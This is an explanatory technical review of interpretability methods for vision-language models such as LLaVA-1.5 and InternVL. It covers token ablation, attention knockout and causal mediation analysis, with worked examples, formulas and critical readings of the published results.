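# Token Ablation, Attention Knockout and Causal Mediation Analysis in Vision-Language Models

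## How image information moves through a vision-language model

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe scenes, answer questions about photos and interpret medical images. Several of them, including LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL, are free to download, so outside researchers can inspect their internals. The models learn in training how to turn a picture into words, so researchers have to reconstruct the steps afterwards. They can do this by overwriting some of the vectors that represent the image, cutting a connection inside the model, or copying an internal state from one run into another, and then checking whether the answer changes. Judging such an experiment requires knowing the model's parts and the routes by which information about the image could reach the answer.

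### From a photo to the first word of an answer

Suppose a photo shows a suitcase on a bed, and the user asks "What is on the bed?" In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked the model LLaVA-1.5 this question as part of a hand-made set of 100. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5. The model is far less capable than current ones, but its design is unusually simple, and many studies in this field use it. It consists of an image encoder, an adapter and a language model.

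The image encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. The software makes the photo square, scales it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. CLIP then turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the vector for a patch on the suitcase may already contain information about the bed or the room when it reaches the language model.

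The adapter converts these vectors into the format the language model uses. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the adapter was a single matrix multiplication; in LLaVA-1.5 it is a small two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the resulting size as 5,120 numbers per patch, the width of the larger of the two LLaVA-1.5 language models. The adapter produces one vector for each vector it receives, so each of the 576 image tokens keeps a known place in the photo, and a researcher can pick out the tokens that cover the suitcase. Neo and colleagues point out that the image tokens have no meaning at this stage when decoded through the model's vocabulary.

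The language model is Vicuna, in a version with 7 or 13 billion parameters. According to Neo and colleagues, it accounts for more than 95% of all parameters in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Its input is a short system instruction, followed by the 576 image tokens and then the tokens of the user's question, called query tokens. Neo and colleagues also began the reply with "It is a" so that the next word had to name the object. The last token of the prompt is then "a", and the model should predict "suitcase" from that position.

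### Hidden states, attention and the causal mask

The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes. After each layer the model holds one vector for every token in the sequence, its hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

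The term $f$ comes from the feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and $a$ is the sum of their contributions.

A head computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (This "query" has nothing to do with the query tokens.) The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$:

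$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. For each token $i$, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one, and $o_i$ is the head's output before a final matrix returns it to full width. The causal mask $M$ is 0 when $j \le i$ and minus infinity when $j > i$. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, each token gives zero weight to the tokens after it.

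Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only module that links different positions. Without the attention term $a$ in the update rule, each hidden state would develop independently through all 32 layers, and no information about the photo would reach the "a" at the end of the prompt. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and converts the result into probabilities. Any information from the photo that affects the first generated word must therefore be in that hidden state, and must have reached it through attention.

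As *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) explains, the mask also lets information flow from image tokens to query tokens, and from both to the words of the answer, but never back. Because the question follows the image, the image tokens have the same hidden states whether the user asks about the bed or the wallpaper. The model can therefore select what is relevant to the question only in the query tokens or the last token.

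### The possible routes

The formulas allow many paths through 32 layers, but these paths fall into a few groups based on which tokens they pass through. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main groups.

On the direct pathway, the last token attends to the image tokens and extracts "suitcase" from them. This pathway also requires information to flow from the query tokens to the last token, because the user's question is available only in the preceding text. Blocking that flow removes the question along with any image content the query tokens may hold, so the result is hard to interpret.

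On the text-mediated pathway, the query tokens first attend to the image tokens, and the last token then gets the visual information by attending to the query tokens. This takes at least two layers, because attention in each layer operates on the previous layer's hidden states.

Other image tokens could also relay visual information. An image token can attend only to the image tokens before it, and the tokens are ordered row by row from the top, so only tokens near the bottom could hold a summary of the whole image. Basu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that LLaVA gathers visual information in late image tokens. Neo and colleagues later tested this idea by blocking attention to the bottom row.

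Finally, image information can pass through special tokens, the markers that close the image or separate the user's turn from the model's. A marker placed after the image can attend to every image token, and all later tokens can attend to the marker. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that a single end-of-image marker in the model Chameleon carries most of the visual information that the text receives. Salazar and colleagues leave special tokens out of both their pathways and acknowledge that some information may pass through these tokens unobserved.

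The architecture determines which of these routes exist. Adapter models all place image tokens in the language model's sequence, but the number and form of those tokens vary. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how InternVL-3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and processes a small version of the whole image alongside several high-resolution tiles. One object then occupies tokens in more than one place. The original Qwen-VL used a trained module to reduce the number of image vectors before they entered the language model. BLIP, an older design, keeps the image outside the text sequence, and the text tokens attend to it through separate cross-attention layers. When BLIP answers a question, a question encoder attends to the image and an answer decoder attends to the question encoder's output, so the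 design itself imposes something like the text-mediated pathway. (The later BLIP-2 is an adapter model despite its name.) Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text together, without starting from a finished language model or CLIP, and both can generate images as well. Serra and colleagues found that image and text vectors stay almost at right angles to each other throughout Chameleon, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10, while in LLaVA-OneVision, a later LLaVA model, the similarity rises to about 0.5 in the last layers. A result about one of these families may well not hold for another.

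### What attention maps and probes leave open

The easiest way to look for a route is to plot the attention weights. In the example, this means drawing the weights $\alpha$ from the last token to the 576 image tokens as a heat map over the photo and checking whether they are high over the suitcase. But a head passes on each weight multiplied by a value vector, and the map shows only the weights.

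*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that attention weights can be misleading. In LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, certain image tokens attract high attention from every text token, though most of them lie in uninformative background. Their hidden states have extreme values in the same few fixed dimensions as the token that opens every text sequence. Blocking text tokens from reading these "sink" tokens barely changed performance, whereas masking an equal number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it markedly. *VisiPruner* (2025) attributes this to the sinks' small value vectors, which contribute very little even when the attention weight on them is large. In one of its examples, the image sinks held about 5% of the attention weight, and when they were removed, nearly all of that weight moved to similar sinks in the system instruction.

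Even without sinks, attention weights would be hard to interpret, because by the middle layers a hidden state may contain information from many positions. Kaduri and colleagues measured attention while InternVL2-76B described images, and found that the query tokens, less than 5% of the sequence, received over 60% of the attention from the generated words. This is consistent with image information reaching the generated words through the query tokens, but equally consistent with the generated words drawing on the instructions themselves, or with some of the query tokens being sinks. Because of this ambiguity, they went on to block attention connections.

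A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as which object is on the bed, from the model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that disagree on whether the model also uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods must then confirm.

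Serra and colleagues' data on the smaller Chameleon model show that attention and content together can fail to predict the effect of blocking a token. Besides the end-of-image marker, the 32nd and last image tokens received a lot of attention. Neither seemed to contain much about the image, by a probe-like measure that checks whether images with similar hidden states belong to the same class. Blocking the 32nd token left the captioning score practically unchanged (0.48 before, 0.49 after), but blocking the last one cut it to 0.32. Serra and colleagues conclude that no special token except the end-of-image marker plays a significant role. That seems right for the larger Chameleon, where blocking the last token lowered the score by only 0.01, but it is difficult to reconcile with the drop in the smaller one.

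### Necessity, sufficiency and use

The design of an intervention determines what it gives causal evidence about. Suppose that both the image tokens and the query tokens encode "suitcase" by the middle layers, and that the model normally uses the information from the image tokens. Three experiments on this model would seem to support different conclusions.

- Necessity: can the model answer without the part? The researcher blocks the last token from attending to the image tokens. The model still answers "suitcase", because the query tokens supply it. The direct pathway is not necessary.
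- Sufficiency: is the part enough by itself? The researcher replaces the photo with noise and inserts the query tokens' hidden states from the original run. The model again answers "suitcase". The text-mediated pathway is sufficient.
- Use: does the model rely on the part in an ordinary run? The researcher keeps the photo and swaps in the query tokens' hidden states from a run on a different photo, with a dog on the bed. The answer stays "suitcase". The model was not relying on the query tokens.

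Someone who ran only the first two experiments might conclude that the model works through the text, which is false by assumption. The text-mediated route is a backup that takes over when the usual route fails. Salazar and colleagues report roughly this pattern for object recognition in Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model, and argue that studies of the same task have reached opposite conclusions partly because they addressed different questions. Treating use as separate from necessity and sufficiency is not yet standard. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, for instance, sorts experiments that copy internal states into only the latter two categories. The swap also gives the model contradictory evidence, a suitcase in one place and a dog in another, which never happens in an ordinary run. It seems to be the best available test of use, but any conclusion about ordinary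 runs is still an inference from an artificial situation.

The three main methods all come from work on text-only language models. Token ablation replaces chosen image tokens with an uninformative vector, usually an average over many images. Earlier studies switched off single components of models such as GPT-2 in a similar way. Attention knockout changes the attention mask so that one group of tokens can no longer attend to another. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to trace how language models recall facts. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a changed input into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that does not, usually by activation patching (copying internal states between runs). *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Judea Pearl's work on causal inference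 and to a 2022 study of factual recall in GPT models by Meng and colleagues. Schaumlöffel and colleagues applied all three methods to the same two model families, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5.

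## Replacing image tokens to find where object information sits

Token ablation is the simplest of the three methods. In the photo of the suitcase on the bed, the researcher would overwrite the tokens that cover the suitcase and run the language model again. As a control, the researcher would run it with the same number of tokens overwritten elsewhere in the image. If the model stops answering "suitcase" only in the first case, it was probably getting the information from the suitcase tokens.

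This outcome was not certain in advance. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so the vectors over the wallpaper could describe the suitcase too. Earlier studies of image encoders supported both possibilities. Joseph and Nanda reported in 2024 that the late-layer vectors of an image classifier tend to match the object at their own location. Darcet and colleagues found that some background patches have unusually large vectors, which seem to hold information about the whole image. If language models relied mainly on these "register" tokens, overwriting the vectors over the suitcase would make little difference.

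### The procedure, the filter and the controls

Neo and colleagues worked out the version of the method that several later studies adopted. They choose a set $S$ of image tokens and replace every token in it with one fixed vector, after the adapter and before the first layer of the language model:

$$\tilde{e}_i = \bar{e} \;\text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \tilde{e}_i = e_i \;\text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{(k)}$$

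Here $e_i$ is the adapter's output for patch $i$, $\tilde{e}_i$ is the vector the language model receives in that position, and $\bar{e}$ is the average over all $N$ image tokens of $K$ = 50,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The average holds no information about the photo being tested. Neo and colleagues preferred it to a vector of zeros because image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, and they wanted the replacement to stay within the range the language model normally receives. The average stays within that range only roughly, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

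They then compared the model's answers before and after the replacement in three tests. They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description named the object, asked "Is there a suitcase in this image?", and asked their 100 hand-made questions, such as "What is on the bed?". The score is the percentage of initially correct answers that become wrong.

Models often name objects they cannot see. A desk with a keyboard and a screen usually has a mouse on it, so a model may well report a mouse even after the researcher has overwritten the mouse's tokens. To filter out such guesses, Neo and colleagues made a second version of each photo with noise over the object, and kept only photos where the model identified the object in the original but not in the masked version. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object with LaMa, an image-editing model that fills the gap with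 plausible background. Such edited images also serve as the corrupted input in activation patching. In their tests, the models still answered "yes" to a question about the removed object in 56–70% of cases, and still included it in a list of visible objects in 27–45%.

Models can answer some questions with little help from the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced whole photos with plain gray or random noise. Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 66% of its original accuracy on questions that pick out an object by an attribute, such as whether the glass bottle is open or closed, but only 32% on questions about how objects relate to one another. If token ablation has little effect on an attribute question, that is therefore very weak evidence about where the model stores information about the object.

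The remaining safeguard is to overwrite other sets of tokens for comparison. Neo and colleagues used three:

- Random tokens, which show how much damage the replacement does regardless of content.
- Register tokens, defined as those whose length is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
- High-gradient tokens, the ones to which a standard attribution method (Integrated Gradients) assigns the most influence on the answer "Yes" when the question is whether the object is present.

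The high-gradient set is another guess about which tokens matter rather than a true control, and it can include tokens on the object itself. The random set is also a weak control because its tokens are scattered over the image, whereas an object's tokens form a connected block. Replacing a scattered token leaves its neighbors intact, and they may hold much of the same information, so random replacement should do less damage. A block of the same shape elsewhere in the photo would be a fairer comparison.

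### Naming objects in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues filtered COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, down to 4,318 photos. Each photo has fewer than four annotated objects and a small target that appears only once. The percentages below are the shares of correct answers that LLaVA-1.5 lost.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
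| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbors | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| High-gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing about 33 tokens on and around the object, less than 6% of the image, does far more damage than replacing 40 random ones. It also beats the 40 tokens with the highest gradients. Even 250 random tokens, over 40% of the image, cost only 24% of the descriptions and none of the yes/no answers. The register tokens hardly matter, which counts against the idea that the language model mainly reads global summaries. (Schaumlöffel and colleagues later found the same in their models.)

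The columns in the original table show decreases, so a higher percentage means a greater impact. The caption incorrectly states the opposite.

The LLaVA-1.5 figures also seem to rest on far fewer than 4,318 photos. In the description and yes/no columns, every percentage for object, register and high-gradient tokens is a multiple of 1/39, and every nonzero percentage for random tokens is a multiple of 1/41, as one would expect from samples of about 40. Samples of that size are easily enough to distinguish 72% from 2%, but the difference between 72% and 49% would be only nine photos. The percentages for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, come in much finer steps and follow the same order. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbors lost 83% of descriptions, compared with 61% for 40 high-gradient tokens and 9% for 40 random ones.

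### Drawing boxes around objects

Schaumlöffel and colleagues extended the method from naming objects to locating them. Their set contains 2,248 annotated objects in 1,720 COCO photos. The model has to list the objects in the photo for classification, and give the coordinates of a box around a named object for localization. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. The score averages the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

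On InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the object's tokens lowered localization from 72.6% to 11.3% and classification from 83.3% to 33.2%. Replacing 32% of all image tokens at random, more than the object usually takes up, left the scores at 66.9% and 82.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, replacing the object's tokens lowered localization from 35.3% to 5.9% and classification from 58.1% to 19.4%. The pattern held on Pascal VOC, another photo collection, although InternVL still named 53% of the objects there when their tokens were replaced.

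Replacing only an object's interior tokens, and leaving its outermost ring in place, lowered InternVL's scores by just 0.3 points in localization and 1.5 in classification. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. It seems more precise to say that the tokens along the edge are enough. The drop is also small partly because their smallest objects cover 0.4% of the image, or two to three patches in LLaVA, and so have no interior to replace.

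To find out how the model derives a box from the tokens, Schaumlöffel and colleagues enlarged objects artificially. They copied random tokens from inside the object over one or two rings of background tokens around it, so a face might have eye tokens below the mouth. The predicted boxes grew with the object in all three models. With one ring, they best matched the true box enlarged by one token on each side, and with two rings, the true box enlarged by two. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this "containerization", meaning that the object's tokens jointly mark out its extent and their arrangement inside that area hardly matters.

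If that is right, shuffling the tokens within the object's outline should not reduce localization accuracy. LLaVA loses 0.0 points in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. InternVL, however, falls 34.9 points, from 72.6% to 37.7%. It loses almost half of its correct boxes, so it clearly depends on how those tokens are arranged, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the effect of this shuffle as slight compared with shuffling the whole image, which leaves InternVL at 4.7%.

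This may be because a rough box requires only knowing where the object's tokens are, while an accurate box also requires details from the edge tokens in their proper places. The three models' losses do rise with their original accuracy (35%, 47% and 73%), but three models are too few to establish a trend. InternVL also merges neighboring patches and processes the object in more than one view, either of which could make it more sensitive. Containerization therefore describes LLaVA well but InternVL only in part.

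By contrast, shuffling all image tokens slightly improved classification in both LLaVA models and lowered InternVL's score by two points. These models barely rely on token order to list what is in a photo.

### Objects in video

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, applied the method to video, where an object occupies tokens in many frames. They used questions from STAR, a benchmark about everyday actions, and kept those that the model answered correctly with the object visible and incorrectly with it masked. In a video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 object tokens lowered accuracy on open questions by 82.7%, against 10.7% for 900 random tokens. In the video version of the later LLaVA-OneVision the loss was only 39.2%. (The largest loss, 92.6%, belongs to object tokens with a two-token margin. Zhang and colleagues give their number as 573 in the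 text and 634 in the table.)

In the controls for LLaVA-OneVision, the image-trained version lost about 15% of its correct answers to open questions whether Zhang and colleagues replaced 13 register tokens, 100 random tokens or 900. Because the loss did not grow with the number of tokens replaced, it is very unlikely to come from missing information. Since the filter kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, any instability between runs would appear as a loss. To check for such problems, *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) recommends writing each token's own vector back into its place, so that any change in the answer must come from the procedure. The check belongs to a test suite for visual tokens that models generate as intermediate steps.

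Zhang and colleagues also replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel" wherever the video showed a towel. Accuracy on open questions recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong name made performance worse. They infer that the model reasons with language-like representations of objects. The experiment shows that the language model can use a word in an image position. But for a question like "Which object did the person pick up?", the inserted word is the answer, and a model that normally uses a very different representation might copy it just as easily.

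### Information outside the object's outline

Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is highly localized to its own tokens. Their filter kept only photos in which the model failed to identify the object when noise covered its pixels. Yet when they replaced the object's tokens instead, the model still mentioned the object in two thirds of its descriptions. Noise acts before the image encoder and replacement acts after it, so in many photos the encoder had probably already copied something about the object into other tokens. Most of this information seems to be in nearby tokens, because replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised the share of descriptions that omitted the object from 33% to 72%. Part of that increase may reflect lost context or patches of the object that the outline missed.

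The studies also define "object tokens" differently. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count every token that overlaps the object by at least one pixel, while Zhang and colleagues count tokens that lie fully inside its bounding box, which includes some background at the corners. Counting more tokens as part of the object makes information look more localized.

There is direct evidence that at least one kind of information, the order of objects in a scene, spreads to background tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) placed three objects in a row and trained a probe to predict each object's position from its tokens as they enter the language model. When they applied the probe to the background, it assigned whole strips of tokens to the nearest object's position. This information also seems to affect answers, since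 amplifying it across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of previously wrong answers about spatial relations in natural photos.

This complicates a result from *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026). Liu, Li and colleagues showed models photos of two household objects and asked for the objects' bounding boxes and spatial relation, such as left or right. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the target object's tokens reduced the localization score from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Widening the replaced area by one token lowered relation accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when the same number of random tokens were replaced. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge spatial relations from the coarse layout of the scene without locating objects precisely.

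That may be so, but the background strips suggest that much of the missing object's position was still available. The replacement could also help, because a block of identical vectors in the shape of a mug shows where the mug was. The same experiment on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 is uninformative because the model's accuracy before any replacement was 24.8% on a choice among four relations. That is about chance, so replacing tokens had little room to lower it.

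How far information spreads also depends on the encoder. Gupta and colleagues estimate that object tokens are 4.2 times more distinguishable in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5. Replacing an object's tokens therefore removes less unique information from LLaVA, which they suggest is why some effects they found in Qwen did not appear in LLaVA. This makes it risky to compare the size of an ablation effect across models, even with identical photos and questions.

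### What to put in place of a token

After a researcher replaces a token, the model may answer wrongly because it lacks the information that was removed or because the new vector misled it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these causes deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or create a combination of internal states that never occurred in training. Only the effect of deletion is evidence of what the original token contributed.

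Li and Janson measure the effect of a replacement as the increase in loss relative to the intact model's own predictions. They consider only replacements that are independent of the current input, and propose using the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ has the value $a$. No input-independent replacement can have a smaller average effect than the optimal constant $a^*$. The expected loss of a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses for each value, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any additional damage from another replacement must come from spoofing, because $a^*$ carries no more information about the input than that replacement does. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient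 descent, starting from the mean, because there is no formula for it.

They compared replacements on GPT-2-small, an early text-only model, which had to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they divided the effect of optimal ablation by that of the alternative. The table gives the median ratio.

| Replacement | What goes in | Effect of optimal ablation relative to this one |
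|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 11.1% |
| Resampled | The value from another, randomly chosen input | 17.7% |
| Mean | The average value over the task's inputs | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | The value from a matched input without the relevant information | 88.9% |

For a typical component, about two thirds of the apparent importance under mean replacement came from spoofing, and nearly nine tenths under zero replacement. These figures are for heads and feed-forward blocks in a small text model, so they should not be applied directly to image tokens. The random-token controls show that the average ImageNet vector does little harm in arbitrary places, but they cannot rule out a more specific kind of spoofing, in which the model treats a blank area on a bed as a pillow.

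A resampled token is riskier in this respect because it may show part of another object. Gupta and colleagues instead used the average of the image tokens in the same photo. This average fits the scene, but it depends on the input and still contains a trace of the object, especially if the object is large. When they repeated the analysis with zeros, most of the differences they tested held up. For one type of question, however, the image region had an effect only with zeros.

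Because spoofing is possible, a changed answer after ablation may be due to the replacement vector rather than the loss of the original content. But if the answer stays the same under even one uninformative replacement, the model did not need that content. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applies this reasoning to four models that generate their own visual tokens while working on a problem. The damage varied with the replacement, but at least one uninformative replacement always left accuracy about the same, so the tokens were not necessary for that accuracy. Testing only a harmful replacement could have led to the opposite conclusion. *Ablate-to-Validate* therefore uses both zeros and random vectors that match the usual distribution. It also tests the correct tokens, which should improve the answers if the model uses their content.

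The researcher could also delete the tokens instead of replacing them. This avoids misleading content but shortens the sequence, which can change the positions of the tokens that follow. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) compares deletion with zero replacement for individual tokens, using questions about everyday photos. The two methods gave similar rankings of token importance, with an average correlation of 0.82.

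### Copies and routes

Ablation can miss information that the model has in two places. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens in InternVL's small overview of the photo, in its detailed tiles, and in both. Classification accuracy fell by 9.5 points when they replaced the tokens in the overview, 6.6 points in the tiles, and 50.1 points in both. A researcher who tested only one view at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much for naming objects.

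The classification results look more like redundancy between the views than synergy, which is how Schaumlöffel and colleagues interpret them. If the model needed both views, removing the object tokens from either one should already hurt classification substantially, but the model does nearly as well with one view as with both. The localization results are more mixed. Removing the object tokens lowered localization by 36.4 points for the overview, 9.7 for the tiles and 61.4 for both, so the overview evidently contributes something that the tiles cannot fully replace. Localization of small objects depends heavily on both views, while for large objects, removing the tiles' object tokens slightly improved it.

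Ordinary image tokens can be highly redundant. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, deleted random image tokens from Molmo and Llama 3.2 as the models processed drawings of colored shapes. The models could still answer questions about whether two given colors or shapes were present after 99% of the tokens were deleted, though some of the remaining accuracy may be guesswork because these were yes/no questions. But performance at counting the shapes halved when half of the tokens were deleted and approached zero at 75%, even though probes could predict the number of shapes from almost any token. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to read the count from only certain tokens, which would leave most copies of it unused.

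A token overwritten at the input can also take up information again in later layers by attending to earlier image tokens. This probably happened with a photo of apples that Neo and colleagues studied. When they translated the hidden states of some background tokens into words, they found numbers that might have been a count of the apples. After they replaced those tokens, the model's description did not change and the numbers reappeared in the same positions, so the language model had apparently produced them itself.

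Finally, the method locates the source of the information but not the path it takes through the model. Once the suitcase tokens are replaced, neither the last token nor the query tokens can get information from them, so both the direct and the text-mediated pathway are blocked. Gupta and colleagues come somewhat closer to tracing the path by replacing hidden states at one layer at a time. If they replace the object at layer 20, other tokens keep whatever information they got from it in earlier layers, so the size of the effect indicates how much the model still depends on the object at that depth. It does not show which tokens get information from the object. To find that out, Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues left the image tokens intact and blocked attention to them.

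## How attention knockout works and what it changes

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how text-only models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". To answer "Apple", a model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation expressed by the rest of the sentence. Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for the larger GPT-J. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject or to the other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. They concluded that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. Overwriting "Beats Music" at the input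 could not have revealed this order, because it removes the subject from every layer at once.

### The procedure

1. Choose the source tokens $S$, which may hold the information, and the target tokens $T$, which may read it. In the suitcase photo, $S$ could be the tokens over the suitcase and $T$ the "a" at the end of the prompt.
2. Choose a set of layers $W$ and the attention heads to block in them, usually all.
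3. Set the mask entries for these pairs to minus infinity and leave the other entries alone.
4. Run the model again on the same input and compare the answer with that of the intact run.

In the notation of the attention formula, where token $i$ reads from token $j$, the new mask is:

$$\hat{M}^{\ell}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T,\; j \in S \text{ and } \ell \in W \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

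The order of the indices is easy to get wrong, partly because papers use the term "source" differently. Geva and colleagues use it for the reading token, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the token being read. The formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper also reverses the two indices. Taken literally, it would change nothing, because it stops image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already does. The large effects they report suggest that their code blocks the right entries.

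### Where the freed attention goes

A token's attention weights must sum to one, so blocking some of them raises the others. Suppose the last token gives a weight of 0.60 to the first token of the prompt, 0.25 to the query tokens and 0.15 to the image tokens. Blocking the image tokens leaves a total of 0.85, and the softmax in effect divides the remaining weights by 0.85.

| | First token | Query tokens | Image tokens | Sum |
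|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Image blocked in the mask | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Image weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 |
| First token blocked in the mask | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

The knockout therefore removes the image's contribution and also enlarges every other contribution by about 18%. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling, removes the image's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Geva and colleagues describe a closely related method, which zeroes the value vectors, as having effectively the same blocking effect as the knockout. This is true for the blocked tokens, but only the knockout enlarges the contributions of the remaining tokens. Serra and colleagues define their knockout as zeroing out attention weights, which could mean zeroing them with or without rescaling.

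The difference is easy to work out for a single head. Let $\beta$ be the total weight on the blocked tokens, $\bar{v}_S$ the weighted average of their value vectors, and $\bar{v}_R$ the weighted average for the remaining tokens. The intact output is $o = \beta\bar{v}_S + (1-\beta)\bar{v}_R$. The two operations change it by:

$$\Delta o_{\text{mask}} = \beta\,(\bar{v}_R - \bar{v}_S), \qquad \Delta o_{\text{zero}} = -\beta\,\bar{v}_S$$

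A knockout thus in effect replaces what the head read from the blocked tokens with an average of what it reads from the others, while zeroing replaces it with zeros. Because both methods substitute something for the blocked content, the spoofing problem from token ablation returns in a new form. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) points out that when the averages for the blocked and remaining tokens are close, rescaling can disturb the output less than plain removal, even if the blocked tokens had a lot of weight. This arithmetic is exact only in the first blocked layer, because later layers compute new attention scores from hidden states that the intervention has already changed.

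Attention sinks are the opposite case, since they combine a high weight with a small value vector. In many language models, the first token of the prompt is such a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats its value vector as approximately zero and shows that a head's output then gets weaker as the head gives more weight to the first token. Zeroing that weight would change almost nothing, but blocking the token in the mask multiplies the query and image contributions by 2.5 in the example.

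Removing a small value vector can still change a model's behavior. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, zeroed the first token's small value vector in a robot-control model. The robot's success rate rose by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another.

### How many layers to block

A model can collect the same information in several layers. If the last token attends to the suitcase tokens in layers 14, 15 and 16, blocking that attention in layer 15 alone may have no effect. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the relation in any single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect, so they blocked a sliding window of consecutive layers instead, using nine of GPT-2's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28 at a time.

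Using a window makes it harder to tell exactly which layers a transfer happens in. If a transfer happens only in layer 15, a nine-layer window covers it whenever the window is centered anywhere from layer 11 to layer 19, so the plot shows a dip nine layers wide. Two transfers a few layers apart can look like one, and Zhang and colleagues saw the two they had identified gradually merge as they widened the window.

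*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compares windows of 1 to 11 layers on the task of recognizing who is speaking in a video. Windows of one and three layers produced small, noisy drops. Windows of nine layers tended to hide the point at which the last token no longer depended on the question, and windows of eleven blurred it, so the study used seven.

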